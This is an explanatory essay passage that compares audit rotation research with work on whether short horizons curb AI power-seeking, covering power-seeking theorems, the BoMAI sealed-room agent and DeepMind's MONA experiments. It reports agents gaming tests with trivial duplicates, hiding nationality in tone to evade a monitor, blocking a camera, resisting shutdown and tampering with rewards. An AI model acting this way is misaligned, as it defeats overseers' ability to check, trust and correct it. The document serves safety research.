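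The largest American study found that rotating audit partners had little effect on audit quality. Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2017), in *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation*, used confidential regulatory data on more than 3,300 clients of six large audit firms from 2008 to 2014. None of their measures of quality worsened as a partner approached the five-year limit, including whether companies later had to correct their accounts and whether government-backed inspectors found faults in the audit. The only sign that a new partner helped was that companies announced more corrections of old accounts soon after one arrived.

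The sample was large enough to detect fairly small effects, such as a drift in accruals (the part of reported profit that isn't cash) of 0.07 percent of a company's assets for each year of a partner's tenure. But no partner in the data stayed far enough beyond the limit to show what happens after ten or fifteen years. Audit quality may have held up because five years is too short for a harmful friendship to develop, or because American auditors fear lawsuits and inspections whatever their tenure.

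Audit firms also prepare for the change of partner. At large clients, the lead partner worked about 16 percent fewer hours in the fifth year than in the third, while total partner hours rose by about 4 percent. Gipper and colleagues infer that the next partner was "shadowing" the current one. New partners at these clients then needed no noticeable extra time in their first year. At smaller clients, where the researchers saw no sign of shadowing, new partners worked about 6 percent more hours in the first year than in the third. Shadowing preserves knowledge, but it may also pass on the old partner's assumptions.

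Audit partners, like Indian civil servants, can also be moved before the schedule requires it. About 38 percent of the partner changes within firms came before the five-year limit. Gipper and colleagues cite Arthur Andersen's removal of Carl Bass from the Enron audit as an example of how a client might get rid of a partner who resists misleading accounts. Their data suggest that many early moves had a better reason. When no retirement, promotion or similar event explained the move, inspectors were about 15 percentage points more likely to have found severe faults in the partner's last audit.

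### Changing the audit firm

Replacing the whole firm disrupts an audit much more. Italy has required audit firms to rotate since 1975, with a maximum term of nine years. Cameran, Marra and Pettinicchio (2015), in *Are there adverse consequences of mandatory auditor rotation?*, found that incoming firms charged less and worked more in their first year, as the table shows. The American figures are from Gipper and colleagues and include companies that changed firms without being legally required to.

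| First year after the change | Fees | Audit hours | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| New partner, United States | 1.4% lower | 2.3% higher | Little change |
| New firm by choice, United States | About 14% lower | About 10% higher | Mixed |
| New firm by law, Italy | 16% lower | 17% higher | Lower for three years |

The table's rows use different baselines: a new American partner is compared with one in the third year, a new American firm with an existing firm that has just changed partner, and a new Italian firm with a normal year. The American fee figures also allow for the hours worked. Even so, changing the firm clearly costs more than changing the partner. A new Italian firm that charges 16 percent less for 17 percent more hours earns about 28 percent less per hour. It recovers the discount later, because fees in the following years rise by more than the discount. Outgoing firms also charge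 7 percent more than normal in their final year.

The American companies that changed audit firm show the trade-off. When accounts later needed correction, the estimates imply that a new firm in its first year was about 16 percentage points more likely to have warned of weak financial controls (the average was 10 percent). But inspectors were about 11 points more likely to fault the new firm's audit (the average was 34 percent). New auditors apparently noticed problems that their predecessors had missed or tolerated, but made more mistakes. However, only 431 companies changed auditor, and companies that choose to do so may be unusual.

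Italian researchers disagree about whether forced changes of auditor improve audits. Cameran and colleagues found that the quality of audited earnings was lower in a new auditor's first three years than later. An older Bocconi University study, described in Accountancy Age's *Study backs fears over auditor rotation*, found that the stock market regulator was most likely to caution auditors in their first year with a company. But *Mandatory Auditor Rotation, Audit Fees and Audit Quality* (2012) found that quality improved after rotation once the researchers allowed for fees. Most such studies infer quality from unusual patterns in reported profits, which can also have ordinary business causes.

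Auditing seems to improve as the limit approaches. Italian auditors could serve up to three terms of three years, and Cameran and Prencipe (2016), in *Mandatory audit firm rotation and audit quality*, found that they became more cautious about a company's profits in the last term. Brazilian mayors, by contrast, stole more when they could not run again. The difference probably comes from who grants the next term. Voters want an honest mayor, but managers may want a lenient auditor, so an auditor who can't be reappointed has one less reason to please them.

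From 2006 Italy also required the lead partner to change after six years. *Empirical Evidence on Audit Quality under a Dual Mandatory Auditor Rotation Rule* (Horton, Livne and Pettinicchio, 2020) compares the two rules. Changing the partner was associated with a 26 to 36 percent reduction in the study's measures of suspicious accounting. Changing the firm brought no further improvement, and investors seemed to trust reported earnings less afterward.

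Horton and colleagues offer another explanation for this evidence, which otherwise looks like a strong case for rotating only partners. An Italian partner knows that a rival firm will eventually examine the accounts, and may therefore be more willing to correct a colleague's mistakes. American partners face no such deadline, which could explain why Gipper and colleagues found so little benefit from rotating them. To test this, researchers would need a period when Italy rotated partners but not firms, and there hasn't been one.

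### The European rule

The European Union adopted mandatory rotation of audit firms after the financial crisis. Its *Regulation (EU) No 537/2014* (2014) has applied since June 2016 to banks, insurers and listed companies. An audit firm must leave after ten years and stay away for four. Member states can extend the limit to 20 years if the company invites competing bids, or to 24 if it hires two firms to audit it jointly, according to the text reproduced in Chartered Accountants Ireland's *Auditing and Assurance Standards and Guidance*. The original proposal would have limited firms to six years, according to Horton and colleagues. The lead partners on an audit must normally change after seven years.

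*Fresh-look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations* (Federsel, 2024) studied the part of European audit reports that describes the riskiest areas of a company's accounts. New firms took a fresh look at which areas to emphasise, whether the law had forced the change or the company had chosen it. New partners within the same firm had limited influence. This is the reverse of the Italian result, but the two studies measure different things, since a new firm may write about different risks without finding more errors.

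Two limits can also leave some partners with little time. Under Italy's original rules, a partner who took over in a firm's seventh year with a client had only three years before the whole firm had to leave. Such a partner has less reason to spend months learning the client's business. EUTRUST's *When Auditor Rotation Creates a Short Horizon* summarises a 2026 article on this problem.

The European rule was also meant to reduce the largest audit firms' dominance of the market. The 2026 seminar paper *Auditor Concentration after a Regulatory Experiment* explains why it might increase that dominance instead. Smaller firms get more chances to bid, but larger ones can spend more on each bid. If a multinational considers only four firms big enough for the job, a forced change moves the work among those four.

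### When broken ties are worth the lost knowledge

A simple model can show how often to rotate someone. Suppose each new inspector causes a one-off loss of c through training and beginner's mistakes. Corruption costs nothing in the inspector's first year and k more in each year after that. If the inspector moves every T years, the average loss per year is

c/T + k(T − 1)/2

The loss is smallest when T is about √(2c/k). With c at 9 and k at 2, the best interval is three years, and the loss is 5 a year. The loss would rise to 9 if inspectors moved every year, because they would always be beginners, or if they stayed for nine years, because their corrupt ties would have time to grow. If those ties grew a quarter as fast, the best interval would double to six years, and if they did not grow at all, rotation would only waste knowledge.

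Short intervals therefore suit jobs that a newcomer can learn quickly and in which an official deals repeatedly with the same few people, such as issuing licences or inspecting cargo. Abbink's results are most relevant to these jobs. Auditing a multinational bank takes much longer to learn, and lawsuits and inspections already limit how far an auditor can go to please a client. A five-year limit on partners is easier to justify when the new partner can shadow the old one, but a rival firm can't easily shadow the firm it is about to replace. The losses found in Italy in the first three years would affect a third of a nine-year engagement and half of a six-year one. A long limit on firms is therefore easier to defend than a short one, and a European company that can keep its auditor for 20 years may lose little by it if the lead partners still change.

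## Why would a shorter horizon make an AI agent seek less power?

Mayors, customs officers and auditors bring their own aims to the job, and a time limit changes only how long they have to pursue them. The designers of an AI agent can partly shape its aims, which gives them more control than any government has over what a mayor wants. They choose which behaviour to reward in training, so they can try to produce an agent that gives no weight to what happens next year. They may fail, because training can instil a different goal that happened to go along with high reward.

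### How an agent differs from an officeholder

Barro's official behaves well to win another term, so a shorter horizon makes him take more. An AI agent's good conduct need not depend on the hope of another run. If training has made it follow instructions, it should follow them on its last run as well as on its first. A shorter horizon then removes a reason to gain power without weakening its reason to behave well. The exception is an agent that has aims its designers would reject and behaves well only so that they will keep using it. Like Barro's official, it may stop behaving well once it has no further runs to lose.

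Operators can also copy an agent. A governor who reaches the limit has to find a relative or deputy to carry on in the same way, but a copy of a model has exactly the same weights. In the essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith notes that copies are more likely than unrelated systems to share long-term goals, which would give them a reason to cooperate. They might still compete, since each copy could want power only for itself. If they do cooperate, stopping one copy after two hours achieves little while a hundred others keep running.

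The effect of a time limit also depends on how fast the agent works. A mayor needs years to learn which contractors will keep a secret, but an agent that can write a program or send a thousand messages in a minute might gain a useful position within an afternoon. The length of a run is therefore a poor guide to how much the agent can do in it.

### Power as a range of options

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) gives the best-known mathematical argument that agents with very different goals would tend to gain power. It describes a simplified world with a finite number of states, like the squares on a board. At each step the agent moves to a state and collects the reward attached to it. The agent is optimal, meaning it always takes the route with the highest total discounted reward.

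The power of a position is, roughly, how well an agent could do from there on average if its goal were unknown. To calculate it, one draws a random reward for every state, finds the best total that the agent could reach, and averages this over all the draws. The formula then leaves out the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer affect, and rescales the result so that it doesn't grow without limit as the discount factor γ approaches 1:

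power = (1 − γ)/γ × (average best total − average reward for the present state)

An early version of the paper, *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power* (2019), includes an example in which the discount factor decides which of two positions is more powerful. From the quick position, the agent can go straight to either of two states and stay there for good. From the slow position, it has to wait one step but can then choose among three states. If every reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the better of two averages 2/3, the best of three averages 3/4, and the waiting step averages 1/2. The quick position therefore has a power of 2/3, and the slow one has a power of

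(1 − γ) × 1/2 + γ × 3/4

This is more than 2/3 only when γ is above 2/3. A short-sighted agent gains more from a modest advantage it can use immediately than from a larger one that comes later.

In one of the paper's examples, an agent can enter a room on the right, enter a room on the left that offers slightly fewer routes, or shut down permanently. Turner and colleagues use their main theorem to prove that, for "most" rewards, going right is at least as likely to be optimal as going left, and going left at least as likely as shutting down. "Most" here means that, among all the ways of swapping any given set of rewards between states, at least as many favour the move with more options as favour the move with fewer. Shutdown does badly in such comparisons because it leaves only one possible future.

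This theorem holds for every discount factor, so it doesn't prove that only far-sighted agents seek power. But "at least as likely" allows for a tie, and the 2019 version shows that there is a tie when γ is 0. An agent that counts only the next reward moves to whichever neighbouring state has the highest reward, and when rewards are random, each neighbour is equally likely to have it. For the case where γ approaches 1, Turner and colleagues consider a small grid with 11 states, where the agent could stay in any state for good. If one of the states represents shutdown, 10 out of every 11 reward functions lead the agent to avoid it.

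A small calculation shows what happens in between. Suppose that an agent can shut down now, or can continue for five steps and then settle in whichever of ten other states pays best. All the rewards are again random numbers between 0 and 1. The chance that continuing is the better choice is

1/2 + γ⁵ × (10/11 − 1/2)

| Discount factor γ | Chance that avoiding shutdown is better |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
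| 0.5 | 51% |
| 0.9 | 74% |
| 0.99 | 89% |
| Approaching 1 | 91% |

A low discount factor therefore removes nearly all of the agent's systematic tendency to stay on. The agent would still avoid shutdown under about half of all random goals, because the next few steps happen to give high rewards. And if the ten states were one step away instead of five, an agent with γ at 0.5 would avoid shutdown about 70 percent of the time.

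The proved results do not show that an agent would take over the world. Turner and colleagues prove their general result about avoiding shutdown only for agents that maximise average reward over an endless future, which amounts to no discounting. They only conjecture that when γ is close to 1, an optimal agent will tend to gather resources at the expense of others. Agents also don't always move to the most powerful position, because a position with more options can be a detour. In an example from Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), one move leads to a position with a power of 3/4 and another to a position with a power of 2/3, but the second move is best for two thirds of goals.

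Real agents are not optimal either. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli extended the argument to several imperfect ways of making decisions, including some that depend on learning. They found similar tendencies whenever a decision process is retargetable, meaning roughly that changing its settings can redirect it from one outcome to another. Most useful agents have something like this property, because their makers want to be able to give them new tasks.

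### When gaining power is worth the time

These theorems count options, but they leave out the cost of acquiring them. Suppose an agent earns 1 point per step for doing its task in a run of T steps. Alternatively, it can spend the first k steps gaining power, for example by breaking into extra computers, and earn nothing in the meantime. After that it earns m points per step. It cares only about points earned during the run. Doing the task from the start gives T points and gaining power first gives m(T − k), so power pays when

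T > mk/(m − 1)

If an agent earns one point per step, and can triple that rate by first spending 10 steps gaining power instead of earning points, then gaining power raises its total only in runs longer than 15 steps. A 12-step cap would be safe, because the agent would end with 6 points if it gained power and 12 if it didn't. But if a more capable agent needed only 2 steps to gain power, the threshold would fall to 3 steps, and under the same 12-step cap it would earn 30 points by gaining power first.

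A discount factor works in a similar way when there is no time limit. Doing the task for ever is worth 1/(1 − γ). Gaining power first is worth mγᵏ/(1 − γ), because the higher earnings start k steps later. Power therefore pays when γᵏ is greater than 1/m, or

γ > m^(−1/k)

When m is 3, the threshold for γ is about 0.90 if gaining power takes 10 steps and about 0.58 if it takes 2. An agent with a γ of 0.8 would therefore seek power if it took 2 steps to gain, but not if it took 10.

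| Steps needed to gain power (k) | Earnings multiplied by (m) | Power pays in runs longer than | Power pays if γ is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 30 steps | 0.96 |
| 10 | 3 | 15 steps | 0.90 |
| 10 | 10 | 11.1 steps | 0.79 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 steps | 0.58 |
| 2 | 10 | 2.2 steps | 0.32 |

The safe limit therefore gets shorter as agents become more capable, whether they gain power faster or make better use of it. A limit tested on last year's model may be too long for this year's. A limit set in hours also becomes looser as agents get faster, because they can take more steps in each hour.

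If gaining power takes k steps, a cap of k steps or fewer makes power useless to the agent, however much it would multiply reward, because the run ends before the agent can use it. With a discount factor above 0, a large enough gain can still make power worth seeking. When the discount factor γ is 0.5 and k is 10, for example, power isn't worth seeking if it multiplies reward by 1,000, but it is if it multiplies reward by 1,100. But the cap works only if the agent gives no weight to what happens after the run, and an agent trained in short runs may still acquire goals that extend beyond them.

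The example leaves out the restraint that Olson saw in settled rulers, because the agent loses only time by gaining power. It also leaves out misconduct that needs no investment. An agent with ten minutes left may still delete the test that its program keeps failing.

### What else has to be true of the agent

The example also assumes that the agent thinks of gaining power, is certain to succeed, and has no objection to the methods. Carlsmith gives a fuller account of what would have to be true for an AI system to seek power in ways its designers did not intend.

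The agent must be able to make plans, and those plans must govern what it does. It must carry them through without drifting to something else. It must also consider gaining power, which requires knowing enough about the world to see how it could gain power and what that power would be good for. Carlsmith calls these the agency prerequisites.

The motivation prerequisites are that the agent cares about some outcome in the world and looks far enough ahead to both gain power and use it. An agent that has to finish a coding task in the next ten minutes may not have time to hack into more computers, even if they would help. Carlsmith adds that the horizon required depends on how quickly the agent can gain and use the power.

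Finally, gaining power has to be the agent's best option. Carlsmith gives the example of an employee who could steal $10 million by hacking her company's payment system. She has a 50% chance of getting away with it, and would then have to live in hiding under another name. Her decision depends on how much she wants the money on those terms, how content she is with her job, how strongly she objects to lying and stealing, and how much she fears being caught. Similarly, an agent with a mild preference for more computing power and a strong aversion to deception might never find stealing it worthwhile, however far ahead it looks.

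If an attempt to gain power succeeds with probability p and otherwise leaves the agent with nothing, pm replaces m in the threshold formula. With m at 3 and k at 10, an even chance of success raises the threshold from 15 steps to 30. If the chance is one in three or lower, seeking power doesn't benefit the agent, however long the run. By lowering the chance of success, good monitoring can therefore make a longer run safe, and a short run can make up for some weakness in the monitoring.

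Carlsmith expects most agents to meet the agency conditions because companies want systems that can plan and carry out long projects. How far ahead these agents will look is harder to predict. Few customers need an agent that looks ahead without limit, and many useful tasks are short, such as checking a program for vulnerabilities. But a client who wants help growing a company over five years or managing a retirement portfolio needs an agent that considers distant results.

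Carlsmith thinks it much less clear that power would be the best option overall. The traditional argument avoids this difficulty by assuming that the system is so far ahead of everyone else that it could take over easily and in many ways. Such a system would have little reason to fear failure, and if it objected to one method, it could choose another. In the terms of the example, p is then close to 1 and k may be very small, so a time limit would protect least against the most dangerous agent.

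### How well the theorems predict behaviour

A tendency that holds across random goals may still be little help in predicting what a particular agent will do. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) tests how far the general claim holds without assuming that agents maximise a discounted stream of rewards. Its agents move through a finite tree of choices and chance events, and their goals concern only the final outcome. One position gives an agent more power than another if it lets the agent bring about a wider range of probability distributions over those outcomes.

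If one option allows everything that another does and more, an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose it. Survival usually meets this test, because an agent that stays on can nearly always produce the same result as a shutdown by doing nothing. An all-purpose resource such as money may meet a stricter test, improving the agent's prospects whatever its goals are. The agent would then accept some sacrifice or risk to get it.

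But most real choices involve trade-offs, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of options and still predict which one an agent with unknown goals will tend to choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes, and an agent must choose between a shield and a lever. The shield lets it rule out any one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. The lever lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 25 percent and leaves each of the others with a chance of about 8 percent. An agent that is happy with nine of the outcomes and dreads the tenth will choose the shield, which guarantees it a good outcome. An agent that wants only one of the ten will choose the lever, because the shield would give it only about an 11 percent chance of getting that outcome. Nobody can say which option offers more power without knowing something about the agent's goals.

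It is easier to predict whether an agent will seek power when it has a good chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome. Almost any agent would want such power unless its prospects were already very good or it stood to lose a lot by trying. The theory predicts much less in a world with many powerful rivals, where trying to gain power is risky and means giving up other things. A short run may help by putting near-absolute power out of reach, but only if the agent cannot continue the attempt in its next run.

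Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that arguments of this kind draw a very strong conclusion from a weak claim. Thorstad doesn't dispute that power would help with many goals, but objects that it doesn't follow that many agents will pursue power, let alone to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help Thorstad, for example, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even with no risk of being caught, because other things matter too.

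Thorstad also doubds that flawed training will produce agents without such scruples. In well-known cases, agents have pursued the wrong goal. One was rewarded for having few unwatered tomatoes in view and learned to put a bucket over its head. But Thorstad argues that many of these cases involve very simple systems, while language models understand a good deal about morality. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible reasons. This is weak evidence about agents, because a model that recognises the right choice in a conversation may not make that choice when it has tools, a deadline and a score to improve.

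Thorstad's criticisms of the theorem are stronger. One is that avoiding shutdown is very different from seeking to disempower people, since an agent that only wants to save whales also has a reason to stay on. Thorstad also questions the counting of options. Designers could replace the single shutdown state with what Thorstad calls Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave and where it only counts sheep. Dreamland contains more options than the rooms do, so by the theorem's logic most agents should go there, and designers would have an easy way to make agents safe. If a sensible agent would instead treat all of Dreamland as one dull outcome, counting states is a poor guide to its behaviour.

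Another criticism is that swapping rewards among states provides little evidence about how trained agents behave. A person who would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her did not come close to having the opposite preference. If blackmail and murder are added to the list of possible crimes, most ways of swapping the person's values would produce a criminal, but the actual person is no more likely to commit a crime.

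Tarsney answers part of this, although the paper responds to a 2024 version of Thorstad's argument. The argument about survival doesn't depend on how many states a designer draws, because it compares the outcomes an agent can bring about. Splitting one dull outcome into a thousand sheep-counting states gives the agent no new ability that it cares about. This deals with Dreamland but not with the objection about swapped rewards, and Tarsney concedes that the paper doesn't show that real agents' goals will resemble random ones. Tarsney thinks the argument also needs the premise that designers can't be confident they have removed a dangerous tendency before they release an agent. If they can't, even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be reason enough to worry.

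Turner and colleagues had made a similar point in 2019. Even though they did not expect anyone to build an agent with random goals, they thought a designer needs a specific reason to believe that a reasonable-looking reward will not encourage the agent to resist shutdown, since so many rewards would.

Thorstad's objections don't refute the threshold example as a comparison between agents that differ only in how far ahead they look, but they do limit how much a short horizon would help. If training usually gives agents scruples like those of an ordinary person, few of them would seek dangerous power even with years to use it, so shortening their horizon would prevent little harm. A short horizon would help most where training often instils the wrong goals, but designers would have to rely on that same training to make the agent short-sighted.

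## Can an agent be built to look no further than its present task?

Researchers have tried to make agents short-sighted by designing them so that planning further ahead gains them nothing. Boxed Myopic AI is a theoretical agent that works in a sealed room and counts only the rewards it receives before the door opens. MONA, a training method that Google DeepMind has tried on language models, rewards each step for its immediate result and for how promising the step looks to an overseer.

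### An agent in a sealed room

In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) worry that a very capable agent could get more reward by seizing control of the reward itself than by doing its work. If a person types in the agent's score, an agent built to maximize its score over many years would do best to overpower that person and guard the keyboard. Cohen et al. designed Boxed Myopic AI, or BoMAI, so that it would gain nothing from such a plan.

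BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator replies with text and a reward between 0 and 1. The operator can leave at any time by pressing a button, which ends the episode before the door opens. Every remaining step then earns zero reward. A time limit ends the episode if the operator doesn't. The next episode begins when an operator returns and the door locks again.

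In an episode with m steps, numbered from 0, the agent at step j tries to maximise

rⱼ + rⱼ₊₁ + … + rₘ₋₁

This sum includes nothing from later episodes, so BoMAI has a short-horizon objective. Within the episode, it looks ahead without discounting. Its memory is not reset between episodes, so it retains what it learned in earlier ones.

BoMAI can affect the outside world only through the operator, who can't act there until the door opens. By then BoMAI has received all its rewards for that episode, and it gives no weight to rewards in any other. It would therefore gain nothing by persuading the operator to go home and build it a data centre. It might still seek power inside the room, for example by flattering the operator.

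All this requires a room that is actually sealed. Cohen and colleagues sketch one in which the operator sits in a glass box, surrounded by two concrete boxes with a near-vacuum inside each. The operator types by blocking laser beams. If air leaks into either vacuum, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the room. They consider the operator's risk much smaller than a coal miner's.

BoMAI would still be useful. A human mentor sometimes takes over for a whole episode, most often when the agent estimates that it would learn a lot from it. Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, and that the mentor takes over less and less often.

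### Rewards that someone could change later

Cohen and colleagues then point out a flaw in their own argument. When the door opens, the rewards for the episode are stored as numbers in a computer, where people can change them. An agent might look for a way to trick the operator into doing something outside that later overwrites its score with a perfect one.

Whether BoMAI would try this depends on what it believes its reward to be. It might believe that the reward is the number the operator types, or that it is the number the computer ends up storing. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both beliefs have predicted the same rewards, so BoMAI can't tell from experience which is right. But an agent with the second belief has a reason to influence the outside world, even though it cares about only one episode.

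This weakens the case that Cohen and colleagues make with a causal diagram, a map of what can affect what. In BoMAI's diagram, no path runs from the agent's actions through the outside world to the rewards of the same episode. They warn that such a diagram doesn't prove the agent will behave well, because the agent acts on its own model of the world, which may contain a path that the diagram leaves out.

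Their solution is to make BoMAI favour models that need little memory. BoMAI starts with a vast collection of possible models of the world, each of them a computer program with a starting weight. It raises the weight of those that predict well, and plans with whichever is most probable. Each program has unlimited memory for calculations between episodes but only ℓ cells during an episode. Its starting weight includes the factor

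β^ℓ

where β is a number between 0 and 1. With β at 0.5, a model that needs ten extra cells has its starting weight cut to about a thousandth. If two models always make the same predictions, the ratio between their weights never changes, so this handicap is permanent.

The penalty applies to the models that would encourage tampering. If the reward in a model depends on what the operator does after leaving, the model has to compute those later events during the episode, when memory is scarce, to predict the reward. If the reward is just what the operator types, the model can treat the outside world as frozen until the door opens and compute what happened there afterwards, with unlimited memory.

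### What the proof depends on

Cohen and colleagues call a model benign if the rewards it predicts don't depend on outside events caused by the agent's actions in that episode. An agent that plans with a benign model therefore predicts no extra reward from gaining power outside the room. They prove that BoMAI will probably come to use only benign models, with a probability that approaches 1 as the memory penalty becomes more severe.

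The proof combines two results with an assumption. With enough experience, BoMAI's preferred model accurately predicts the outcomes of the actions BoMAI actually takes. With a severe enough penalty, that model probably uses no more memory during an episode than a perfectly accurate model would. Cohen and colleagues assume that any model that is this accurate but not benign needs more memory than the perfectly accurate one. If all three claims hold, the preferred model is benign.

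The assumption rests on the idea that modelling a room and the world outside takes more memory than modelling the room alone. As evidence, Cohen and colleagues looked at successful programs for ten simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole. Programs for more complicated tasks generally used larger neural networks. A task that needed two numbers to describe it had a network 20 units wide, and two tasks that needed 24 numbers had networks 400 and 1,600 units wide. This is weak support because programmers choose the size of a network partly by habit, and none of the tasks contained another in the way that the world contains the room. Cohen and colleagues say that it doesn't settle the matter.

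The assumption is also stronger than it sounds. A model has to be accurate only about actions the agent takes, so it could predict those well with little memory and still be wrong about something the agent has never tried, such as sending a message that would make the operator tamper with the computer. The assumption rules out every such model, including those whose error takes almost no memory to store.

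In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) kept the assumption but refined the penalty so that a program can't avoid it by storing information in its internal states instead of memory cells.

The theorem also gives no date by which BoMAI becomes safe. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the agent would learn early on that an open door means no more reward, long before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans involving it. Nobody can build BoMAI to test this, because it would have to simulate the whole world many times over.

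An agent that doesn't care about the outside world also has no reason to avoid harming it. BoMAI could threaten to damage it unless the operator gives a high reward. Cohen and colleagues think such a threat would be hard to make credible, because only the operator could carry it out, and the operator could leave without doing so.

However, people would consult BoMAI to act on its answers, so doing nothing is a poor defence against bad advice. BoMAI earns reward for a treatment plan that convinces the operator, whether or not the plan works. Cohen and colleagues suggest asking it in a later episode for the best argument against its earlier proposal. In another version, two agents argue opposite sides of a question in the same room, and both lose if the door opens early. Cohen and colleagues regard deception as a problem that people can fix by trial and error once the agent has no goals outside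 the room. Trial and error is reasonable for a faulty proof, but less so for a drug that harms patients years later.

### Approval in place of outcomes

Reward hacking means earning high reward in ways the designers did not want. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, distinguish hacks that take one step from hacks that take several. A chatbot that flatters a user for a good rating needs only one step. A multi-step hack involves at least two steps that earn the high reward only together, such as covering a camera and then doing what the camera would have caught. Multi-step hacks resemble power-seeking because the early steps put the agent in a position to earn more later.

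Developers usually deal with reward hacking by noticing it and changing the reward. This fails if the agent's plan is too sophisticated for anyone to recognise as a hack. MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) is meant to prevent even these hacks.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the training procedure adjusts each action according to the discounted total of every reward that follows it in the run. Under MONA, it adjusts each action according to

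r₀ + a₀

where r₀ is the immediate reward and a₀ is the overseer's approval. To give approval, the overseer estimates how much the action helps with the rest of the task, without seeing what actually happens next. The discount factor is in effect zero, but the agent can still learn to carry out long plans because the overseer thinks ahead on its behalf. The overseer can be a person, a scoring program or another language model.

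A made-up example shows the difference. An agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. It gets one score for the quality of the tests and another for how many of them the program passes.

| Tests the agent writes | Score for tests | Score for program | Total that ordinary training counts | Score that MONA counts when the agent writes tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten varied tests | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
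| One easy test, ten times | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.8 |

Ordinary training favours the easy tests because they make the second score easier to earn. MONA favours the varied tests as long as the easy ones look slightly worse to the overseer, who doesn't need to know that easy tests are part of a hack.

Farquhar and colleagues state this as a theorem about incentives. By their definition, an agent has an incentive to control something if its action can affect that thing and thereby affect something its objective counts. An agent under ordinary training has an incentive to control every later state and reward in the run, while a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the immediate result of its action, the immediate reward and the overseer's approval. The MONA agent therefore gains nothing by preparing a later hack, but it still gains by misleading the overseer about the present step.

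The theorem rests on a causal diagram, so Cohen and colleagues' warning applies here too. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA removes the incentive for multi-step hacks but does not guarantee that none will occur. An agent might stumble on one because the preparatory step happens to score well. A model may also have picked up other aims earlier in training, since a short-sighted objective does not ensure short-sighted goals.

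A shorter horizon doesn't always mean lower reward, either. In one small decision problem they constructed, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 points, while one that looks two steps ahead loses 91. As a rule of thumb, they still expect longer horizons to produce more capable agents with more opportunity for hacks.

### Tests, loans and a camera

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three experiments. In each experiment, both methods used the same scores for every step and differed only in how far ahead they optimized.

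The first experiment resembled the example above. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Another copy of the model judged whether each test was correct, but was not told to check whether the tests covered the whole problem. Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement through training.

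After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent had learned to cheat. When it was asked to sort a list of numbers, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and then wrote a program that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent sorted the list. It scored lower on the reward measured in training, but its programs did better on separate tests that neither agent had seen. The pattern held across ten training runs for each method.

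In the interview *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval* (Filan, 2025), the host asks why MONA didn't also produce trivial tests, since these were correct and should have scored just as well. Lindner, one of MONA's designers, replies that the judge probably slightly preferred thorough tests despite its instructions. The researchers did not try a judge that scored only correctness. Using one would be like raising the score for easy tests to 0.9 in the made-up example, which would leave MONA with no incentive to produce one kind over the other. MONA's success here therefore seems to depend partly on the overseer finding the preparatory step a little odd, as Lindner thinks human overseers usually would.

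In the second experiment, the model had to decide on loan applications without considering the applicant's nationality. It first wrote a summary that left out nationality, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. It then accepted or rejected the application after seeing only the summary. The researchers had rigged the data so that the correct decision was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones, while cash flow matched the correct decision only 70 percent of the time.

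A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so an agent that relied on cash flow would average

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4

The ordinary agent scored higher than this, which should have been impossible without knowing the nationality, yet it almost never set off the monitor. It had learned to hide the nationality in its tone. Given two applications that differed only in nationality, it described the English woman's finances more harshly than the Welsh woman's. When the researchers switched only the nationalities, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply, while the MONA agent's score stayed near 0.4 with or without the switch.

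The monitor didn't cause the secrecy. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, so the agent earned points for mentioning nationality, and it still hid the information in its tone. They suspect the model was reluctant to mention nationality before this training.

The third experiment used a simple computer game on a four-by-four grid. The agent is meant to push one box into a hole, where a camera detects it and ends the game. But the agent earns a point for every box, so it can score higher by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both into the hole. It loses 0.01 points for each step. If the honest route takes 5 steps and the hack takes 15, for example, the agent earns 0.95 points for the honest route and 1.85 for the hack.

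Here the researchers varied how many steps ahead the agent looked. An agent that looked one step ahead and received accurate approval pushed in one box, as intended. As the horizon lengthened, more agents blocked the camera. When the approval was less accurate, agents needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but some horizons still gave good results without any hacking. When blocking the camera took two or three boxes, longer horizons became safe. This fits the earlier calculation that power is worth gaining only in long enough runs. In a real task, designers wouldn't know how many steps the shortest hack takes, so they would have to guess cautiously.

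MONA can also undo hacking that an agent has already learned. An agent that always blocked the camera learned to push in one box instead when the researchers trained it further with MONA. So MONA doesn't work only by keeping agents from discovering the hack.

None of these experiments tests power-seeking on a large scale. The camera game comes closest, because the agent disables a form of oversight to earn more, but it takes place on only 16 squares. The two language-model tasks have only two steps each.

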